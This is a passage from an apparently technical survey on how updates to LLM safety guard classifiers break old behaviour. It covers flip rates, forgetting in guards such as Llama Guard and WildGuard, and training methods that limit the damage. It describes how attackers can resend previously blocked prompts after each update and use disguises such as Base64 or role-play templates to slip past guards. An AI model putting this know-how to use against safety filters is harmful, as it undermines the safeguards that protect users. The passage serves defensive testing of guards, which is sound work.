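A guard's negative flips are of two kinds: harmful content that it used to block and now misses, and acceptable content that it used to allow and now blocks. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, draw the same distinction for malware detectors, which can start missing known malware or start flagging legitimate files. (A later section gives flip rates for such detectors and describes a training penalty that lowers them.) Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 cases above were harmful and that the flips fell like this:

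| | Cases | Old version right | Broken | Fixed | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 850 | 120 | 70 | 800 |
| Acceptable | 9,000 | 8,350 | 180 | 330 | 8,500 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,200 | 300 | 400 | 9,300 |

Overall accuracy rises by a point even though recall falls from 85% to 80%. The false positive rate falls from 7.2% to 5.6%, and because acceptable cases are far more numerous, this improvement outweighs the lost recall. In live traffic with 1% harmful content, a combined flip rate would almost entirely reflect the acceptable traffic.

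The identity also holds within each row, so recall can stay level while the set of harmful prompts that get through changes completely. An attacker can save every prompt the guard has blocked and resend them all after each update with little effort. In the example, 14% of the harmful prompts that the old version caught would now succeed. The 70 newly caught prompts do little to offset this, since the attacker needs only one that works. If only 1% of blocked prompts flipped, and they flipped independently, an attacker with 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Prompts built from one template probably flip together, so an attacker with only one template is less likely to succeed, but if one prompt gets through, many of the others probably will too.

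When an update starts blocking acceptable traffic, ordinary users may find that a request they have made for months suddenly fails. A lower overall false positive rate does little to help them. Yan and colleagues make the same point about photo software, where a new mistake on an old photo feels like a step backward even if the average has improved.

A threshold change is the simplest illustration of the negative and positive flip rates. If a team raises the threshold, every negative flip is newly missed harm and every positive flip is acceptable content newly let through. If the team lowers it, negative flips are acceptable content newly blocked and positive flips are harm newly caught. A change to the weights can produce all four kinds of flip at once.

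### Early evidence from images and text

Yan and colleagues at Amazon measured flips in image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows the results for four kinds of update, with the positive flip rate calculated from the identity.

| What changed | Old error | New error | NFR | Implied PFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the training run | 30.2% | 30.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
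| A larger network | 30.2% | 25.9% | 4.9% | 9.3% |
| Twice as many training images per class | 28.6% | 23.7% | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Twice as many classes (tested on the original 500) | 19.3% | 23.7% | 8.1% | 3.7% |

In the first row, the team trained the same small network twice on the same data. The two versions were almost equally accurate, yet replacing one with the other would cause new errors on more than 6% of images. Two copies of ResNet-152, a bigger network, differed only in their starting weights and both reached 78.3% accuracy, but they disagreed on 10.4% of images. Replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with ResNet-152 still gave an NFR of about 3%.

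Adding classes caused the most damage, and this row most resembles a guard learning new categories of harm. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that new classes shrink the margins between existing ones, so a slight shift in a decision boundary can overturn even a confident, correct prediction. The comparison with guards is loose because a guard with a yes-or-no output gains no class when its policy expands, though it must redraw the same boundary to include more kinds of content.

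A small fine-tune starts from the deployed guard's weights but may still change old behaviour. When Yan and colleagues added images or classes, they started the new image model from the old one's weights and still found negative flips.

Xie, Lai and colleagues found the same pattern in text in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021). They fine-tuned BERT on seven classification tasks, then repeated this with different random seeds. Average accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 84.1%, but on average 4.3% of cases changed from right to wrong. That rate ranged from just under 2% on a sentiment task to 11.4% on a task with about 300 test cases, where accuracy also fell by four points.

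Upgrading to a larger BERT had a similar effect. On the task of spotting duplicate questions in about 40,000 pairs from Quora, accuracy rose by 0.35 percentage points while 2.82% of cases broke. The upgrade broke about 1,130 pairs and fixed about 1,270, for a net gain of around 140.

To see where the flips fell, Xie and colleagues also generated ten groups of sentence pairs, each testing one linguistic skill, and ran 500 cases from each group through the old and new models. Each model tended to get nearly all of a group right or nearly all of it wrong. In one group that swapped active and passive voice, the old model got almost everything right, but the larger new model broke 90% of the cases. The new model broke 9% of the cases in a related group and 42% in a group where one word had been replaced by a synonym.

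This clustering matters for guards because a small overall flip rate can hide the complete loss of one skill. If prompts in a particular disguise make up 0.5% of a test set and an update makes the guard miss every one of them, overall accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point. Unrelated fixes could easily offset that drop. Reporting flips separately for each type of attack would expose the loss.

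### Gains and losses that nearly cancel

In larger models, newly broken and newly fixed cases can almost cancel out. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) studied compressed versions of two "decision models", language models that choose one answer from a fixed list, much as a guard does. A 4-bit version of the larger model got six fewer questions right than the original out of 31,275, but 436 answers had gone from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right. *Chinese Decision* (2026) reports that in another family of decision models, 8-bit compression changed accuracy by at most 0.018 points over 307,900 decisions, although between 948 and 1,240 answers changed correctness in each direction.

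Some flips are not caused by an update. Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted the same compressed model with the same settings and found that up to 0.92% of 2,400 decisions changed. With different serving software, restarts changed none. *Chinese Decision* reports that merging a LoRA adapter's small matrices into the main weights, which would change nothing in exact arithmetic, altered 0.45% to 0.68% of top answers. A team that tests a guard with the adapter separate and ships it merged has therefore tested a slightly different guard from the one it ships. Before attributing a flip rate of half a percent to an update, a team should run the old version twice in the setting it will use and compare the decisions.

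Randomness is a bigger problem when a model samples its answers. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each and counted a change only when it exceeded the variation expected from repeated sampling. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but while 11.0% of questions reliably improved, 10.3% reliably got worse. Physics had a disproportionate share of the losses, while economics, law and psychology gained.

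Cacioli then compared this with the usual method of running each version once with sampling turned off. Of 329 questions that appeared to flip, 83 showed no reliable change under repeated sampling. Of 425 that had reliably changed, the single run missed 179, because the chance of a correct answer had moved without crossing the line between right and wrong. A guard that outputs a score offers a cheaper way to see such movement. If a harmful prompt's score drops from 0.98 to 0.55 at a threshold of 0.5, it has not flipped, but it may well flip at the next update. (The section on regression suites covers statistical tests for flips.)

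### Can a team predict which cases will break?

If a signal reliably predicted which cases an update would break, a team could check those and skip most of the rest. Sheng and Lu looked for such a signal in six updates to open models of seven to nine billion parameters: Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral v0.2 to v0.3, Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, and Llama 2 to Llama 3. They treated the Llama 2 to Llama 3 update separately because the new model was so much stronger than the old one.

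They tried two kinds of signals. The first kind came from a single version and included its confidence in its answer, the gap between its top two choices, and how widely its attention was spread over the input. The second kind measured how much the two versions differed in their answer probabilities, in the likelihood they assigned to the same text, and in their internal representations of that text.

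The main test used only cases that the old model had got right. Sheng and Lu fitted a logistic regression that used the new model's confidence to predict which of these cases flipped to wrong. They then checked whether adding another signal raised the AUC, which here measures how well the prediction ranks flipped cases above those that stayed right. The table gives the AUC range for confidence alone across the five main updates.

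| Benchmark | Task | Once-right cases that flipped | AUC, old model's confidence | AUC, new model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | 25–29% | 0.74–0.84 | 0.82–0.85 |
| GPQA | Multiple choice | 29–47% | 0.65–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3–24% | 0.54–0.68 | 0.62–0.78 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 5–55% | 0.55–0.70 | 0.57–0.68 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 10–25% | 0.44–0.64 | 0.42–0.80 |
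| MBPP | Programming | 10–14% | 0.48–0.70 | 0.62–0.79 |

Confidence worked best on multiple choice. For programming and the harder mathematics, likelihood-based signals added information more often, but the same signal could help with one update and hurt with another. On HumanEval, one of them raised the AUC by 0.215 for the Gemma update and lowered it by 0.112 for the Mistral update. These numbers are rough because each HumanEval comparison had only 10 to 17 flips. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one, and no signal worked everywhere.

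Low confidence from the old model was also a poor guide to which cases would flip. When Llama 3 replaced Llama 2, its AUC for predicting flips on MMLU-Pro was 0.30, well below chance, so the broken cases tended to be ones where Llama 2 had been more confident. Yan and colleagues had seen a weaker version of this in images, where negative flips had relatively high uncertainty but overlapped heavily with the other cases.

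A guard chooses between two answers, so its task is closest to multiple choice, and the MMLU-Pro row is the most relevant as well as the most encouraging. But the new model's confidence is of limited use when a team has labels, because the team has to run the new version to get it and can then count the flips directly. The signal would be more useful on live traffic, which lacks labels, but it is much weaker there. When Sheng and Lu stopped restricting the test to cases the old model got right, the signal's AUC on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63, probably because many low-confidence cases were already wrong before the update and so could not become negative flips.

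Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the three examples they give, only one signal produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a benchmark with just 164 problems. Falling back on the old model repairs some negative flips but loses some positive ones.

### What this means for choosing test cases by confidence

A team that stores its guard's scores can find the borderline cases before training an update. Borderline cases are those that score close to the threshold in use, which may not be 0.5. The kind of update determines whether these are the right cases to test.

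They are a good choice for compression, where the change behaves much like random noise added to each score. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) models this for compressed reward models, which judge which of two answers is better. Let z be the gap between the two options before compression, divided by the typical size of the noise. The predicted chance of a flip is then

P(flip) = Φ(−z)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. A tie flips half the time, a case with z = 1 flips 16% of the time, and one with z = 3 flips about 0.1% of the time. In 30 combinations of model and compression method, between 88.9% and 100% of flips had z below 2. Blagojevich and Sunderland found a similar concentration. On their smaller model, the 16% of questions with confidence below 0.7 contained every flip from one 8-bit method and 86% of those from the least faithful 4-bit method. That 4-bit method still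 flipped 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original model had been at least 90% confident.

Flips are less concentrated near the decision boundary when an update changes the scores more than slightly. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), which studied models converted to run on phones and similar devices, found that small margins identified the flips only where the conversion had preserved accuracy. Retraining can move the boundary, and a case far from the old boundary may then end up on the wrong side of the new one. The old model's confidence predicted flips with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro and much less on other tasks, so a suite of borderline cases would miss many of the flips that retraining causes.

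A team that retrains its guard also needs to test cases the old version handled confidently. It should pay particular attention to harmful prompts that the old version blocked with high scores, because attackers may have kept them and nobody expects them to start working. The team should also report flips among borderline cases separately. A test suite of borderline cases will normally have a higher flip rate than live traffic, so a combined rate would not be accurate for either.

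### Flips in robustness

An update can also leave a verdict unchanged while making it easier to overturn. Angioni and colleagues call this a robustness negative flip. In their setting, an attacker may change each pixel of an image by a small fixed amount. A flip of this kind occurs when an attack algorithm finds no change within that limit that fools the old model, but does find one that fools the new model:

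RNF rate = (cases that withstood attack on the old model but not on the new one) / (all cases)

Each model needs a new attack run against it. Replaying the altered images that failed against the old model would miss new weaknesses, because a different alteration may fool the new model. The result also depends on the strength of the attack, since a case may appear robust only because a weak attack missed an alteration that works.

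Angioni and colleagues used 2,000 test images to compare seven image classifiers trained to resist such attacks. Even when the new model was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of images became vulnerable. In one update, the share of images that the attack could make the model misclassify fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. By the same calculation as before, 144 images had become robust and 126 had become vulnerable.

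Ordinary regression tests would catch few robustness negative flips, which are images on which the old model withstood attack but the new one does not. Such an image is also an ordinary negative flip if the new model gets it wrong without any alteration, but Angioni and colleagues found that this was rare. Reducing ordinary negative flips can even increase robustness negative flips. In one of their updates, a fine-tuning method designed to prevent ordinary negative flips cut them from 3.3% to 1.1% of images, while robustness negative flips rose from 5.3% to 40.4%.

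These rates don't transfer directly to guards that read text, because a "small change" to text has no equally clean definition. The nearest equivalents are misspellings, odd spacing and close paraphrases. A team could take harmful prompts that the old guard blocked in every such variation the team tried, then run the same search, with the same number of attempts, against the new guard. If the new guard still blocks a prompt's original wording but lets it through with two letters swapped, a test on stored prompts would miss the failure, but an attacker who routinely tries variations would soon find it.

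## How much do guard models forget when they are fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning can break a small share of a guard model's cases, such as 3%, or remove most of an ability at once. Researchers call the second outcome catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on new data without the old data loses much of what it could do before. In experiments on guard models, losses have ranged from apparently total to none visible, and the amount seems to depend heavily on what the update contained.

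### How new training overwrites old ability

Nothing in ordinary fine-tuning protects old abilities, because the training software never processes an old example and so never registers an error on one.

How far an old verdict moves depends on how much the old input overlaps with the new ones inside the network. Take a single layer that turns an input k into an internal representation h = Wk. One training step on a new example b subtracts η δ k_bᵀ from W, where η is the step size and δ is the direction in which moving b's representation would increase the error. The representation of an old input a then changes by

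Δh_a = −η (k_b · k_a) δ

The product k_b · k_a measures how much the two inputs overlap. If it is zero, the output for the old input doesn't change. Prompts to a guard always overlap to some extent because they share a template and usually a language, so a training step on one prompt also changes the outputs for the others.

Over many steps, these movements can add up or cancel. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simplified model in which every input has a component of strength α that it shares with all the others, plus a component of its own. Early in fine-tuning, the representation of every old input moves at a rate of roughly −α times the average δ over the new examples. The old representations barely move if the new examples need different corrections, because the average is then close to zero, but they all shift together if the new examples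 need the same correction. This shared shift comes first, because the part specific to each of the n new examples has a weight of only 1/n.

Palit and colleagues studied the recall of facts, so applying their findings to guard models is an extrapolation. If they carry over, an update consisting entirely of harmful prompts may make the guard label harmless prompts "unsafe" too, because every correction pushes it toward that label. Adding harmless prompts to the update should cancel much of that shift.

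### Hidden or erased?

A model can suddenly lose accuracy and still retain the underlying ability. Palit and colleagues trained a language model on invented biographies in two groups, A and B, and then on new people whose answers resembled only those in group B. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered even though A never reappeared in the training data, and then declined slowly. The collapse came from a shift shared across facts, which hid the old facts without erasing them. Training reversed this shift once it started to make the new facts harder to tell apart. The slow decline came from small changes specific to each fact, which accumulated and did not reverse.

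Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, had already measured how much a model retains after such a drop in accuracy. They taught a model to answer questions about 100,000 invented people, then trained it on 20,000 new ones. Accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. They then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Even when they did this at the end of the new training, the model scored 96%.

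The same happened with a chat model's refusals. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant lowered its safety score on one benchmark from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the score back to about 99%. According to *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), such a repair usually takes 50 to 100 examples and one to three passes through them, whereas knowledge that is really lost requires retraining on the full data.

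A guard whose ability is hidden still fails in production, and the failure is just as serious as if the ability were lost. However, a team may be able to repair such a guard in an afternoon. The repaired guard is another new version, so it needs its own tests.

### Three guards trained on harmless instructions

The most alarming result comes from Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned three guards on harmless data in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. The guards were IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0-2B, Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard, an open guard built on Mistral-7B. The researchers trained them on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions paired with helpful answers. They used LoRA on 4-bit weights and passed through the data three times, for about 190 weight updates. They chose this set-up to imitate a company adapting a guard to a field such as medicine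 or law.

They gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to sort its outputs into refusals, compliance and ambiguous text. They also recorded the network's activations on a separate set of 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, and calculated several measures of how well the guard kept the two groups apart. The table gives three of these measures for the last layer. CKA measures how similarly two versions of a network arrange the same inputs, and is 1 when the arrangements are the same. The distance is measured between the average harmful and the average harmless activation, and the separation score is that distance divided by the spread within the groups. "With penalty" refers to a training method described below.

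| Guard | Version | "Refusal" | Ambiguous | CKA | Distance | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | Original | 85% | 15% | 1.00 | 12.19 | 0.68 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | With penalty | 75% | 20% | 0.98 | 11.36 | 0.55 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Original | 5% | 90% | 1.00 | 12.34 | 0.62 |
| | Fine-tuned | 15% | 75% | 0.83 | 9.97 | 0.47 |
| | With penalty | 25% | 65% | 0.83 | 11.25 | 0.54 |
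| WildGuard | Original | 35% | 65% | 1.00 | 11.03 | 0.97 |
| | Fine-tuned | 5% | 90% | 0.83 | 7.94 | 1.01 |
| | With penalty | 20% | 80% | 0.86 | 8.64 | 1.08 |

Granite Guardian went from 17 refusals in 20 to none. Hossain and colleagues explain this with a "specialization hypothesis", which holds that a guard concentrates its ability to recognise harm in a few internal directions, making it efficient but brittle. They note that the refusal rates of general-purpose chat models fell by only about 55 percentage points in earlier work with similar data.

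These numbers probably don't measure what a guard can detect. Llama Guard prints "safe" or "unsafe" and never refuses, so searching its output for refusals is the wrong test. Before fine-tuning, Llama Guard 3 scored 5%, or one prompt in 20. But when *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model as a classifier, it caught 98.0% of the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench and 97.2% of those in HarmBench, another public benchmark. After the fine-tune that was supposed to damage it, its refusal score rose to 15%, a change of two prompts.

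The training data cause a second problem. Alpaca teaches a model to answer requests and contains no classification examples, so a guard trained on it may stop printing its verdict even if it can still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This may have happened to WildGuard, whose "refusals" fell from seven to one while its separation score rose slightly. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the damage to WildGuard lay in how it turned its internal representation into a decision. A better test would have ignored the generated text and compared the logits for the guard's two verdicts, as Shieldstral does, then computed the AUC on labelled prompts. A high AUC would mean that the guard had lost its output format rather than its ability to tell the prompts apart.

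Granite Guardian's distance, separation score, CKA and cosine similarity between old and new activations are all exactly 0.00, which is suspicious. A distance of zero would mean that the model has nothing left to discriminate with. However, activations made up entirely of zeros would produce this pattern, and so might a numerical fault in the run. The other two guards were fine-tuned with the same recipe and kept a CKA of 0.83. Granite Guardian may really have collapsed this far in 190 small updates, but somebody should repeat the run before relying on the result.

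Even if the figures are accurate, they do not show that guards are more fragile than chat models. The comparison uses only one of the three guards, and the guard and chat models took different tests. Fine-tuning on ten examples also removed all of the measured safety of Zheng and colleagues' chat model, though those examples were written to make it obedient. Ordinary fine-tuning damages chat models to varying degrees. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared public fine-tunes with the models they came from and found that most had got worse overall, but with no uniform collapse in safety.

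### Stronger evidence from WildGuard

Hossain and colleagues also ran WildGuard on four benchmarks of harmful prompts and reported the attack success rate.

| Version | Overall | AdvBench | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.2% | 14.0% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 17.1% | 27.0% | 18.8% | 13.0% | 9.4% |
| With penalty | 3.6% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 4.0% | 2.1% |

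The percentages are consistent with 392 prompts in total, with 36 successful attacks before fine-tuning and 67 after. An increase that large is unlikely to be chance, and the attack success rate rose on all four benchmarks. It rose most in the malware and hacking category, from 10% to 40%.

It is less clear what counts as a success. For a classifier, it would naturally mean labeling a harmful prompt acceptable, but Llama Guard 3 judged the outcomes, and reading a label doesn't require a judge. The figures may instead measure how often WildGuard wrote something harmful, though that would be an odd thing to measure in a guard. Either way, WildGuard behaved worse on harmful prompts after fine-tuning on harmless instructions, and its failure rate probably nearly doubled from a fairly low level.

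### A penalty on internal movement

To prevent the damage, Hossain and colleagues propose Fisher-weighted safety subspace regularization (FW-SSR). Before training, it uses the activations on the 80 probe prompts to find 32 directions in each chosen layer that best capture the difference between harmful and harmless. During training, it penalises the guard for moving along them:

total loss = task loss + λ · Σ ‖F ⊙ Uᵀ(h_new − h_old)‖²

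Here h_old and h_new are the activations that the untouched guard and the guard in training produce on the same probe prompt. U holds the 32 directions, F gives each direction a weight, and the sum runs over the layers and is averaged over the probe prompts. Despite the name, F is computed from the average squared activation along each direction, not gradients, so directions with large activations get the most protection. The strength λ starts at 0.1 and rises when the task and the penalty pull the weights in opposite directions. Under the published settings, λ can change by at most 2.5% every 20 steps, so it could only reach about 0.125 over 190 steps, and this adaptive part probably contributed little.

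With the penalty, Granite Guardian's refusal rate was 75%, and WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%, below the original 9.2%. The WildGuard result is impressive but incomplete, because Hossain and colleagues report no false positive rates, and a guard that simply flagged more of all inputs, including harmless ones, would show the same improvement.

They attribute WildGuard's gain to a sharper boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. The text reports that the distance between the two grew from 37.1 to 62.7, but in the main table it shrank from 11.03 to 8.64. The two sets of numbers may come from different layers or prompts, but only the first supports this explanation. The internal measures also favor the penalty, because it trains the guard to preserve its activations on the same probe prompts that the measures use. Those prompts included only 38 different harmful ones, and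 the 40 harmless ones were 20 factual questions, each used twice. The penalty may have protected less well in categories with few probe prompts, such as physical harm, where attacks succeeded 0% of the time before the penalty and 10% of the time with it, though that difference could be a single prompt.

### Learning a new attack from harmful prompts alone

Teams are more likely to update a guard to recognize a new attack than to train it on general instructions. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested updates for new attacks on a small guard they built by fine-tuning GPT-2, an old language model with 137 million parameters, on about 19,000 short prompts from the Aegis safety dataset. When a prompt's internal representation is unusually far from those of the training data, the system treats the prompt as out-of-distribution and uses it for a LoRA update.

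The experiment covered ten attack types, including Base64 encoding, translation into Zulu and several role-play templates. For each type, the guard learned from about 50 prompts, one at a time, and was then tested on 50 others. It typically reached its best result on a new attack after two updates. Yang and colleagues also measured F1 on 954 familiar prompts and compared LoRA with full fine-tuning.

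| Update method | New attacks blocked, average | F1 on familiar prompts, median | Range over ten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 99% | 0.852 | 0.848–0.856 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.800 | 0.800–0.801 |

With LoRA, F1 changed by at most 0.4 points during the updates, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the guard forgot very little. Full fine-tuning lowered F1 by about five points, but it may have left the guard blocking nearly everything. The familiar set contains 640 unsafe prompts and 314 safe ones, so a guard that blocked every prompt would have 100% recall, 67% precision and an F1 of 0.803. If Yang and colleagues computed F1 for the unsafe class, as is usual, the fully fine-tuned guard did no better than that. Its score was also almost exactly the same after every attack, as it would be if the guard blocked nearly everything.

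This is plausible because the updates contained only harmful prompts. The shared shift that Palit and colleagues describe would lead the model to block everything, and nothing in the data would reverse it, since a model that blocks everything makes no errors on harmful prompts.

LoRA's F1 of 0.852 is better, but the false positive rate could still be high. A guard with that F1 on this set would wrongly block 30% of the safe prompts if its recall were 85%, and 57% if its recall were 95%. F1 stayed level during the LoRA updates, which makes a large change in either direction less likely, but false positives could still have risen while missed harmful prompts fell, or the reverse.

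In these tests the guard went back to the same starting checkpoint before each new attack, so damage could not build up. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which one guard learned all ten attacks in sequence. It blocked 100% of the test prompts for every attack, or 98% on average when training on each attack stopped early. They take this as evidence that the guard remembers earlier attacks. But they tested it on each attack immediately after it had learned that attack, so the result shows only that it could still learn. To measure retention, they would have needed to return to the first attack after the tenth. They would also have needed harmless prompts, since a guard that blocks everything passes this test perfectly. (A later section covers a production study that used AdaptiveGuard as a baseline.)

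### A small classifier trained in two phases

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) retested a model on its earlier tasks after training it on new ones. They trained Mamba-130M, a compact language model, in two phases. The first used about 500,000 examples of hate speech, toxic comments and personal data. The second used about 510,000 ordinary and obfuscated jailbreak examples, with none of the first-phase data. The table gives F1 at the end of phase one, after one pass through the phase-two data, and at the checkpoint they selected after three passes.

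| Task | End of phase one | Phase two, one pass | Phase two, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.032 | 0.948 | 0.960 |
| Personal data | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.980 |
| Hate speech | 0.859 | 0.789 | 0.803 |
| Toxic comments | 0.628 | 0.303 | 0.301 |

The guard learned to detect jailbreaks almost from scratch but lost half of its F1 on toxic comments. Nearly all of that loss occurred in the first of three training passes, so stopping after one pass would not have prevented it.

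F1 fell far more for toxicity than for hate speech, but much of that difference comes from the test sets. About half of the hate-speech cases are positive, compared with 8% of the toxicity cases, so the same false positive rate lowers F1 far more for toxicity. The precision, recall and accuracy that Majhi and colleagues report for the final guard imply that it wrongly flagged about 36% of acceptable texts on both tasks. It still caught 89% of toxic comments and 92% of hate speech.

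So the guard could still detect toxic comments. Its F1 before phase two implies a false positive rate of at most about 10% on that task, so the rate had at least tripled. The new training may have raised the scores of comments in general. If so, a higher threshold for that task would recover some of the loss, and Majhi and colleagues could check this without retraining. But the guard handled personal data almost as well as before, so the effect varied by type of input. Personal data is also much easier to detect, as a simple classifier that used only 100 text features reached an F1 of 0.988 on it.

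### Twenty rounds with mostly harmless prompts

DARWIN is the most encouraging case. Qi and colleagues started with Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, an open guard model, and updated it 20 times, each time from the previous version. In each round, an automated attacker tried up to 20 disguised rewrites of each prompt to make the current guard misclassify it. The attacker rewrote harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so that the guard would not treat a strange format alone as a sign of harm. Another model then removed rewrites that had changed the prompt's meaning.

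Each round trained the guard on 500 examples, of which 450 were harmless. Half were disguised prompts and the other half were the same prompts in their original wording. The two halves counted equally in the loss, so the guard had to keep classifying plain prompts correctly while it learned to classify the disguised ones. Training updated all the weights at a low learning rate.

After 20 rounds, the guard's recall was higher than Qwen3Guard's on all nine harmful-prompt benchmarks, with the average rising from 84.7% to 95.0%. The largest gain was on S-Eval, from 52.0% to 90.0%. These are aggregate scores, so the guard may still miss some prompts that Qwen3Guard caught.

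The false positive rate varied widely between tests. The guard wrongly blocked almost no ordinary questions, 2.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest that look dangerous, and 20% of the harmless half of JailbreakBench. Blocking 20% would be too much for most products, but none of the six other guards in the comparison, including Qwen3Guard, did better. The updates therefore did not cause the problem, and may have reduced it. These results call for some caution because the harmless training prompts came from OR-Bench, which is the same general kind of collection as XSTest and JailbreakBench.

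Qi and colleagues then repeated the training with less harmless data, which is the most direct test of what protects a guard.

| Training data | Harmless JailbreakBench prompts wrongly blocked | Everyday questions (PIQA) wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts, plain and disguised | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| Harmless prompts, plain only | 41.0% | 18.5% |
| No harmless prompts | 75.0% | 41.8% |

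PIQA's questions are about everyday physical tasks, so a guard that blocks 42% of them is unusable. A team that tested only for missed attacks would still have chosen this guard, the worst of the three, because removing the harmless data raised recall on harmful prompts.

DARWIN also includes the retention test that AdaptiveGuard lacks. Qi and colleagues saved the attacker and the guard at seven stages and ran every attacker against every guard, with up to 60 attempts per prompt. Later guards resisted the early attackers better than earlier guards did. This is stronger evidence than replaying old attacks would provide, because each attacker searched for new ones.

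They also kept some families of attack out of the whole process and tested the guards on a fixed set of those prompts. The share that got through fell from 54% at an early stage to 26% at the last. This is evidence that updates can improve a guard's handling of unfamiliar inputs, though it comes from one guard and one training run. The attacks were absent from DARWIN's training, but Qwen3Guard's earlier training may have included similar ones.

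### Which updates caused heavy forgetting?

| Update | Harmless examples with labels | Weights trained | Effect on old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three guards on Alpaca | None | LoRA | From unclear to an apparent total loss |
| AdaptiveGuard, one attack | None | LoRA | F1 steady at about 0.85 |
| AdaptiveGuard, one attack | None | All | F1 of 0.80, about the same as blocking everything |
| Mamba-130M, phase two | Only from jailbreak datasets | All | Toxicity F1 halved, mainly through false alarms |
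| DARWIN, no harmless prompts | None | All | 75% of harmless JailbreakBench prompts blocked |
| DARWIN, full recipe | 90% of the data | All | Recall up on all nine benchmarks, 20% of the same prompts blocked |

Guards forgot a lot after updates that left out their old task or included only one of its two answers, and little after updates that contained many harmless examples and plain versions of the disguised prompts. DARWIN's ablation is the best evidence for this because it changed only the data. Comparisons between studies are much weaker evidence because the guards, learning rates and tests all differ.

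LoRA seems to help when the data are one-sided, as in AdaptiveGuard, but it did not prevent forgetting in the guards that Hossain and colleagues trained on Alpaca. DARWIN changed every weight and forgot little. Mistral compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a broad mixture of safety data and found no significant difference. The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning probably matters less than the contents of the update. The number of training steps does not explain the pattern, since DARWIN's 20 rounds add up to more weight updates than Hossain and colleagues' single fine-tune.

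For testing, the type of error a guard develops matters as much as the amount. Forgetting mainly caused false alarms in Mamba-130M and in DARWIN without harmless data, and probably in the fully fine-tuned AdaptiveGuard. All three could therefore do well on the natural test after adding a new attack, which is to check that the guard now blocks it and still blocks the old ones. A team needs harmless prompts from each of the guard's older tasks to notice the damage, and disguised harmless prompts to find out whether the guard has learned to recognise the harm or only the disguise.

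## Which training methods keep old behaviour intact?

DARWIN's guard forgot little because every update included plenty of harmless prompts. A team may not have such examples, either because it deleted old user data for privacy or because the old training set belongs to the company that built the guard. Researchers in continual learning, the study of models that learn in stages, have developed several methods for limiting forgetting, some of which need no old data.

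### How the methods work

Replay stores some old examples and mixes them into the training data for the update. A variant called dark experience replay (DER) also stores the old version's raw scores and trains the new version to reproduce them. Another variant, averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM), uses the stored examples only to correct the direction of training. It computes the gradient g on the new data and the gradient r on the stored examples. If the two conflict, meaning that g · r is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

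g_corrected = g − (g · r / r · r) r

Cumulative retraining goes further than replay by training on all the data collected so far. Each round takes more compute than the last, and the team has to keep all the data.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task:

total loss = loss on new data + (λ/2) · Σ F_i (w_i − w_i,old)²

Here w_i is a weight, and F_i measures how strongly the old answers depend on it. The team calculates F once from old examples and can then discard those examples. λ sets the balance between keeping old behaviour and learning the new task.

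Learning without forgetting (LwF) needs no old examples. The team runs the old version on the new examples and records its outputs, then trains the new version to predict the new labels while keeping its outputs close to the recorded ones.

Positive-congruent training (PCT), which Yan and colleagues devised for image classifiers, puts extra weight on the cases that the old version got right:

total loss = loss on new data + λ · Σ (α + β · c) · ½ ‖f_new(x) − f_old(x)‖²

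The f terms are the two versions' raw outputs for an example x, and c is 1 if the old version classified x correctly and 0 otherwise. When β is zero, this is nearly the same as LwF.

Weight averaging happens after training. The team takes each weight from the old and new versions and blends them:

w = α · w_old + (1 − α) · w_new

(This α is unrelated to the one in PCT.) Averaging is especially simple for a LoRA update, where the new weights are W + BA. The average is W + (1 − α)BA, so the team only has to scale down BA.

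### Quarterly updates to a malware detector

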